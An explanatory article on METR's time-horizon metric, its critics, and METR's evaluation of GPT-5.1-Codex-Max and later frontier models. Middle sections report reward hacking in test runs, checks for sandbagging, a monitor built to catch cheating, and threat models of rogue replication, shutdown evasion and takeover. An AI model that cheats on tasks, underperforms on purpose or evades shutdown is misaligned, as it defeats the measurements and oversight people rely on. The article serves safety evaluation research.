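# METR from October to December 2025: time horizons of new frontier models

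## What is a time horizon, and what trend had METR found before October 2025?

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests what the most capable AI models can do without human help, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, because those skills underlie the catastrophic risks it is most concerned about. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

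*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure to get round a problem with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Models tend to go from failing nearly all of a benchmark's tasks to passing nearly all of them, after which the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. Scores from 2019 and 2025 therefore usually come from different tests and can't be plotted on the same chart. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview recorded in September 2025 (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the aim was a single vertical axis that works across many years.

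### How METR measures it

The original task suite has 170 tasks in three groups:

- **HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They run from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a minute, to projects of around 30 hours.
- **RE-Bench** (Research Engineering Bench) supplies seven hard machine-learning problems, each rated at eight hours. In one, the solver must repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are in scrambled order.
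- **SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. METR wrote these so that it could place early models on the chart at all, since models from before 2023 fail everything longer than a minute.

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them in the same computer environment that the models use. It kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts, discarding failures and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated those times. METR's own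 staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (here mainly Python and a command line) and runs it step by step as an agent. A program marks every attempt pass or fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, and an attempt below that mark fails even if it made good partial progress. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

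A model's success rate is high on tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a success curve through these results, and a research note that METR published in March 2026 gives its formula most plainly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The time horizon is $h$, the task length at which $p$ is one half, because the bracket is zero when $t = h$ and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's passes and fails, giving less weight to tasks that have many similar tasks in the suite.

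For working by hand it is easier to think in odds, since the formula makes the odds of success equal to $(h/t)^\beta$. Take an invented model with $h$ = 120 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.8. A 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, so the odds are $4^{0.8}$, about 3 to 1, and predicted success is about 75%. An eight-hour task is four times the horizon, the odds turn round to 1 to 3, and success drops to about 25%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the odds reach 4 to 1. That is 120 divided by $4^{1/0.8}$, or about 21 minutes. With a slope of 1.6 the same two-hour model would have an 80% time horizon of about 50 minutes, so two models with equal time horizons can differ a good deal in how far one can rely on them. (METR's own fits use logarithms to base 2, in which a slope of 0.8 becomes 0.55. The horizons come out the same.)

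### The trend up to September 2025

Kwa and colleagues applied this to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and plotted each time horizon against the model's release date. The time horizons ranged from a few seconds or less for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means they grew exponentially, doubling every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). The 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long and doubled every 213 days.

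Time horizons seemed to be growing faster among more recent models. Using only 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days, about three and a half months, but they had much less confidence in this trend because it was based on so few models. People often round this to four months and sometimes mistake it for the main result. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the finding of the original plot, whose long-run figure was seven months. By the summer of 2025, METR was leaning towards the view that progress had sped up, and its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) described recent progress as possibly "even faster than the long-term trend".

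There is a statistical reason to be careful with the 2024 figure in particular. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's later data without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks of two to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly harder for a model than a three-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth itself.

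At the start of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR had added the model in August.

### What the number does not mean

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current figures. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

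The 50% success rate depends partly on luck from run to run and partly on which task the model gets. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The figure also covers only the kinds of tasks in the suite, which are mostly programming, machine learning and security. METR's follow-up work on other fields found similar exponential trends but very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The human times come from testers with little or no background on the code they were given, so METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelance contractor. In the 2025 paper's test of five real issues from a METR codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

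### Witkin's objection and Kwa's reply

Some readers think these qualifications are reason enough to discard the graph. In *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay, Nathan Witkin begins by criticizing the tasks. A program scores every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgment. None of the tasks involves other agents, few punish a single mistake, and the environment doesn't change on its own while the model works. METR had listed these limitations itself in 2025, and had scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. The average was 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin points out that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline finding.

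Witkin is right that models do worse on messier tasks. For each extra point of messiness, their success rate was about eight percentage points lower than a task's length would predict. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates on tasks under an hour had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half, so the messiness data do not support the further idea that progress on realistic work had stalled. The rise also implies that the best models were passing at least 40% of the short messy tasks, so length probably explains part of Witkin's 30% figure.

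Later evidence also tends to support his view of the level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update from November 2026, reports tests on longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. However, Naam's METR figures are reconstructions from a different capability index, not horizons that METR measured.

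Witkin's more serious criticism is that METR's human times, and therefore its time horizons, are almost certainly too high. METR found its testers largely through its staff's professional network and collected about three timings per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so an average tester could earn more by working slowly. Contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. METR agrees about the direction of the error, and its own page describes the human times as likely overestimates of what a professional needs in the course of a normal job.

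Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, set out his view of the metric's limits in a note for METR, also in January 2026. He concedes a lot:

- The figure for any single model is imprecise, and the error bars mean what they say.
- Benchmark builders pick tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which can bias the selection.
- AI companies train models on automatically gradable tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate real-world performance.
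- Reasonable changes in how METR handles human times could move horizons by more than a quarter.
- A two-hour time horizon does not mean that people can hand over two-hour tasks, since some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or better.

Kwa still defends the slope of the trend. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, and over that range the slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If every human time is five times too long, correcting the times would divide every horizon by five and leave the doubling time unchanged.

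Witkin anticipated this and argues that the errors are not uniform. Specialists might do the long tasks far faster than METR's testers, while the short tasks leave little room for going faster, and the true curve would then be shallower. As a rough estimate, suppose the times for two-second tasks are right and those for hour-long tasks are five times too long. The rise from two seconds would then end at about 12 minutes instead of 59, which is 8.5 doublings instead of 10.8, and the doubling time would go from seven months to about nine. With the full eighteenfold error, it would be about eleven. That would be a serious correction, but growth would still be exponential and fast. But Witkin also cites METR's finding that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Fixed overhead like this inflates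 short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so removing it would make the curve steeper.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, and included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two testers raises or lowers them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

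Witkin told readers of Transformer, which published his essay, that they should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is improving at software engineering. That seems too strong for the six-year trend, which would hold even if the errors were considerably larger than the ones he documents. His doubts are more persuasive over short periods, when a new model's time horizon may be no more than double its predecessor's and a twofold error in the long tasks could account for the whole gain. Kwa reports that his METR colleague Tom Cunningham raised a similar concern. Cunningham pointed out that the human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

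## What did METR conclude about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max?

In November 2025 METR used the time horizon to help judge whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new model OpenAI built for long programming jobs, was dangerous. METR tested the model before release and published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* on 19 November. METR concluded that the model was a small step beyond GPT-5, and that another six months of development at OpenAI would pose low risk of two specific dangers unless progress suddenly sped up.

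The first danger is AI R&D automation, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or causes rapid feedback in AI progress in some other way. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people, keeps them and evades shutdown. METR regards both as precursors of an AI takeover, and thinks takeover is unlikely while models can do neither. It did not assess misuse or the model's alignment. It also left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had examined for GPT-5 in August, because a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

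### Access and independence

METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November. This was unusually fast, since METR says elsewhere that a time horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. The final results include 385 runs on the longer tasks, about four per task, which is fewer than METR usually does.

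METR could also read the model's reasoning, but only through a connection that let OpenAI retain the data. METR doesn't run its private tasks over such connections, which is probably why it looked at reasoning only on public tests.

Running tasks can't settle everything METR wanted to know, so on 5 November it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. OpenAI answered the most critical ones five days later:

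- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results.
- It had shared with METR any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

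METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR says there was an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions or their tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR (2026) attached nearly the same note to its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

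### The result

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes, with a confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% time horizon was 26 minutes.

METR called this an on-trend improvement because it fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling times and was statistically compatible with both. The interval is so wide that this is a weak test. The comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unrepresentative set of tasks would shift both figures together. The gain over GPT-5 was 18% in about 15 weeks, compared with the roughly 40% that a seven-month doubling time would have produced. The new model was still above the seven-month trend line only because GPT-5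 had been further above it.

METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text adventure game written to a specification. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, but one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 did. Six of the ten attempts used the early checkpoint.

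The failures are consistent with the measured time horizon but add little evidence for it. The two time horizons imply a success rate of roughly 16% on 20-hour tasks, so one or two successes in ten attempts would have been typical, and zero would have been unsurprising.

### Could METR have underestimated the model?

In a safety assessment, an underestimate matters more than an overestimate, so METR mostly checked for ways the true figure might be higher.

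METR first checked the model's 385 runs for reward hacking. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of them, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14 as cheating, which they rescored as failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models in an earlier test, so it probably missed few. Although the 14 runs were less than 4% of the total, counting them as successes would add over an hour to the time horizon.

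METR also read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs to check whether the tasks were flawed. It found seven that were ambiguous or required something the agent had no means of doing. Dropping them raised the time horizon by 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models didn't change. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it looks for flaws only in tasks that the model failed.

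| Scoring | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Reward hacks count as successes | about 3 h 50 min | upper end about 10 h |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | not published |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17.4 h |

METR judged that even the last row "still seems far from concerning".

The original task suite might also have been too easy to measure a much stronger model. To test this, METR calculated the score of an imaginary agent that does as well on each task as the best real model did. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, so the suite could measure a longer time horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but only to a limited extent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November notes that most of the tasks take people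 eight hours or less and that the best models could already complete many of them. METR was building longer tasks.

More tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would probably not have helped the model much, because its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. METR allowed it 32 million, the most it had ever given a model, partly because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action.

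The scaffold's effect on the result is harder to rule out. OpenAI had trained this model for compaction, which lets it keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. METR tried a simple scaffold with compaction and OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. With Codex, the estimated time horizon was under an hour. METR couldn't run these tests on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex suits a different style of work.

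OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that METR may not have made full use of compaction. OpenAI credits compaction for much of the model's improvement on long cybersecurity tests, where the model could use up to ten context windows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got slightly better results with compaction overall but worse ones in some settings. If one scaffold can cut the time horizon to about a third, a better one might raise it noticeably. METR accepts this possibility but thinks it is unlikely to change its conclusions.

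Finally, METR checked for sandbagging by examining the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. It calls this evidence weak. METR expects that a model like this could easily recognise one of its tests, and none of the transcripts came from HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo found higher rates of strategic sandbagging than in GPT-5 on some tasks. METR relied more on the fact that its measurement agreed with other benchmarks, its staff's impressions and OpenAI's expectations.

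### The six-month forecast

METR's assessment was mainly about the models OpenAI might build next, because an AI system could speed up research or escape control inside the company before any public release. METR therefore based a deliberately high projection on the past growth of OpenAI's models.

The calculation began by resampling METR's data many times. Each resample gave one plausible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, $h$, and one plausible doubling time in days, $D$. METR then projected the time horizon $t$ days after the model's release as

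$$H(t) = h \cdot 2^{(t+60)/D}$$

The extra 60 days allow for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model internally two months before the release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections, which only one in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about five and a half hours by the end of April if it doubled every seven months, and to about nine and a half hours if it doubled every four. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes by then, it would have to double about every three months or start higher.

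METR then rounded up to 20 hours and used that as the ceiling for the rest of its argument, saying that most reasonable versions of the calculation stay below it. METR had chosen the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in the 20-hour figure, but outsiders cannot check that information.

### From 20 hours to low risk

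A model at the ceiling would fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game after only playing it. METR expected such a model's 80% time horizon to be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

METR added that agents do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Models that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's trial with early-2025 models, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI, even on short tasks.

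Tenfold acceleration would require AI to do engineering almost without oversight, and METR thought models at this level would be too unreliable for that. If people must still read, understand and correct the AI's code, and this takes more than a tenth of the time they would have spent writing it, their work can't become ten times faster even if the AI writes instantly.

METR argued that rogue replication would require a model to carry out much more complex operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. This argument is plausible but rests on judgement. METR reported no test of whether the model could acquire or defend resources, and did not derive the time horizon at which replication would become feasible.

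The argument is weakest where METR assumes that the trend will hold. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute is the most likely way for six months of development to become dangerous, and METR excluded both from its forecast. It acknowledged that it could not rule them out and that it had been making projections for only about eight months. The 20-hour ceiling was also higher than the original task suite could measure well, so METR would have had trouble telling whether a later model had passed it.

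The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's confirmation that METR was not missing key information, which an outside reader can't test. In its system card, OpenAI cites METR's finding of low risk and lists this confirmation among the supporting evidence.

### How the forecast turned out

By the end of April 2026, METR had measured three newer OpenAI models. It added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February, at about 6 hours 34 minutes, and GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February, at 6 hours 30 minutes. GPT-5.4 followed on 10 April, at 5 hours 42 minutes. All three were less than half the forecast's 13 hours 25 minutes. The first two figures predate 3 March, when METR corrected a statistical mistake. METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which would put those two figures further below the forecast.

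These measurements use the expanded task suite, so they aren't strictly comparable with the forecast. METR (2026) introduced the new suite in January with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also scored higher, so the three later models would probably have been even further below the forecast's ceiling on the original suite.

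Still, a projection designed to be too high 39 times out of 40 should be hard to exceed, and the forecast also covered models that OpenAI had not yet released. If OpenAI's internal models are 60 days ahead of its public releases, those it had in late April would have been released in late June. METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol at that time, estimating a time horizon of about 11.3 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate is still below the projected 13 hours 25 minutes, but much closer, and the interval extends well past 20 hours.

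The forecast applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, probably had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't say whether the model had passed 20 hours.

Reward hacking also became a much bigger problem for the measurements. Counting runs with reward hacking as successes raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about 40%. For GPT-5.4, it raised the figure from 5.7 hours to about 13, according to an article by Smith on the news site gentic.news that is labeled "AI-Generated". GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, and counting those runs as successes raised its estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of the three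 figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend.

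## How long were the tasks Claude Opus 4.5 could do, and did the quarter's results fit the trend?

METR published time horizons for four models in the last quarter of 2025. The longest was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November. This was about double GPT-5's figure from August, and much longer than a seven-month doubling time would have given. The faster rate that METR had tentatively found among 2024 models would have produced almost exactly this result, but the measurement was too imprecise to show which rate was right.

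| Model | Date published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 October | 1 h 53 min | 59 min to 4 h 12 min | 21 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 19 November | 58 min | – | 12 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min |

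The Sonnet 4.5 measurement is dated 30 September in METR's log, but METR announced it on 9 October. The interval and the 80% figure for Sonnet 4.5 come from later METR data, in which its time horizon on the same tasks is 2 hours 2 minutes. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking also come from later data.

Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5's. A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, so METR's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that the model could keep working on software for 30 hours, though some readers thought it did.

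Kimi K2 Thinking is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. METR ran it through a hosting company, Novita AI, so any fault in Novita's setup would have lowered the result. Its time horizon of 58 minutes was about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out nearly nine months earlier. The trend is based on the best models at each date, so only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 from this quarter affect it.

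Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also came out in the quarter, but METR didn't publish their time horizons until February 2026. On the expanded task suite, Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon was 3 hours 57 minutes and GPT-5.2's was 6 hours 34 minutes, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been ahead of Opus 4.5 before METR announced the Opus result.

### Why was Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon so short?

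Opus 4.5 had by far the longest 50% time horizon, but its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, five minutes shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's and about the same as GPT-5's. This is because its success curve is flatter. The published figures imply a slope of about 0.59 for Opus 4.5 and 0.86 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On a 15-minute task, the predicted chance of success is 85% for Opus 4.5 and 88% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curves cross at about 45 minutes, and on an eight-hour task the predicted chances are 43% for Opus 4.5 and 28% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

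Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon doesn't show that the model had become worse at short tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't measure the 80% time horizon separately from the 50% one. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that a model's 80% time horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

Something like this seems to have happened to Opus 4.5. It succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take four to 16 hours. A curve that always falls with task length can't match this pattern, so the closest fit is a shallow curve.

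Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR showed this in a March 2026 research note on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The same change made little difference to other models' 50% time horizons, so failures on easy tasks don't explain Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

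The apparent stagnation in 80% time horizons disappeared when METR expanded its task suite. The new estimates were 32 minutes for GPT-5, 41 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 42 for Opus 4.5.

### How many tasks does the result depend on?

METR did not believe the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval. It said the original task suite had too few long tasks to rule out a 20-hour time horizon, but that it would be surprised by one, given its staff's experience with the model and the model's scores on other benchmarks. Opus 4.5 had also failed every task longer than 16 hours, though its success curve predicts it would pass about a quarter of them. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

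*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from the time of the Opus 4.5 announcement, argues that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. In 2025 the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, and the original task suite has just 14 tasks between one and four hours. Many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics are public, so a company could train its models on similar problems and raise their time horizons, perhaps without meaning to.

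The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks but had a time horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, which pulled the whole curve down.

The worry about training is reasonable, and one of the 2025 paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his own list of concerns. But the 14 tasks don't account for most of Opus 4.5's gain. METR fits the curve to tasks of all lengths, and its charts show moderate improvements on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour and of two to four hours, and the largest improvement on tasks of four to 16 hours. This mostly moves the problem to longer tasks, though, because the original task suite has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just six of those.

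*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that METR's choice of curve might produce exponential growth almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking for himself in the comments, tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and got wider intervals but a similar trend.

The METR employee's explanation is that task lengths in the suite are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' overall success rates have risen at a roughly steady pace. A small rise in the success rate therefore produces a large proportional increase in the time horizon. According to another commenter, Opus 4.5 succeeded 75% of the time across the suite and GPT-5 70%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was twice as long. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that five-point gap would amount to eight or nine tasks. A reader who projected Anthropic's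 earlier progress forward thought Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of schedule, compared with four and a half months based on its time horizon.

### Had growth sped up?

The quarter's two record-setting models came out five days apart but imply very different doubling times for the time horizon. The doubling time is about 430 days if measured from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and about 101 days if measured from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. The second figure rises to 188 days on the expanded task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon more than Opus 4.5's.

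Two models can't show whether the quarter's results fit the trend, because an error in either model's estimated time horizon changes the doubling time so much. Even if GPT-5's figure were exactly right, Kwa's figures of 3.5 and 6.5 hours for Opus 4.5 would imply doubling times of 177 and 72 days. The first is close to the long-run trend, and the second is far shorter than any METR had reported.

Trends across many models are more informative. METR recalculated them in January 2026, when it introduced the expanded task suite. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to reward-hack. It also replaced its own software for running tests with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and obtained these doubling times:

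| Models included | Original task suite | Expanded task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Time horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. The agreement in the top row is less impressive than it looks because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old figures in both columns.

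On either suite, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, as one would expect if growth had sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also rose about twice as fast from early 2024 as before. A common explanation is that AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for success on tasks that a program can grade. Some forecasters who accepted this explanation expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then be using too much of the companies' computing power to keep expanding so quickly.

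METR was cautious about how much growth had sped up, because the answer depended on its choice of tasks. On the expanded task suite, the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These revisions make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

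The 131-day doubling time falls within the original suite's confidence interval. But METR calculates that interval as if it had drawn an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should be closer together than the interval suggests. The 34-day gap therefore shows that the choice of tasks matters a good deal.

Changing the software mattered less, though it showed how much a single model's result can vary. When METR reran the same models on the original tasks using Inspect, Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by about a third, from 122 minutes to 164, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270.

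Uncertainty about how long tasks take people is a bigger problem for the most recent models. METR had timed people on only five of the expanded suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR found in its March note that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest will tend to be those whose lengths METR overestimated, so models that succeed on them will appear to have longer time horizons than they do.

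To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured the change in time horizons and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. The estimate was very uncertain, but removing the error might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of zero to 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected. On the expanded task suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 50% longer than GPT-5's, and a 30% reduction for Opus 4.5 alone would remove nearly all of that lead.

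I would therefore put little weight on the exact doubling time since 2024.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. Its software penalised steep slopes, a common way to stop a statistical model from fitting extreme values, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its time horizon came out too long, while weak models' horizons came out too short. The penalty also tended to lower 80% time horizons.

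After the correction, Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports the contents of METR's data file in October 2026. This was close to the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR first announced, because the March reduction almost cancelled out the January increase. The model's 80% time horizon had risen from 27 minutes to about 49, so the 50% horizon was now six times as long as the 80% horizon, down from nearly 11 times. GPT-5.2's 50% horizon fell to about 5.9 hours, and its 80% horizon rose to 66 minutes.

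The correction barely changed the trend. According to Metavert, METR currently estimates that the time horizons of models since 2023 double about every 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

### What later measurements show

Growth in time horizons showed no sign of slowing in early 2026. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, is about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April. An increase from 4.9 to 16 hours in four and a half months implies a doubling time of less than three months.

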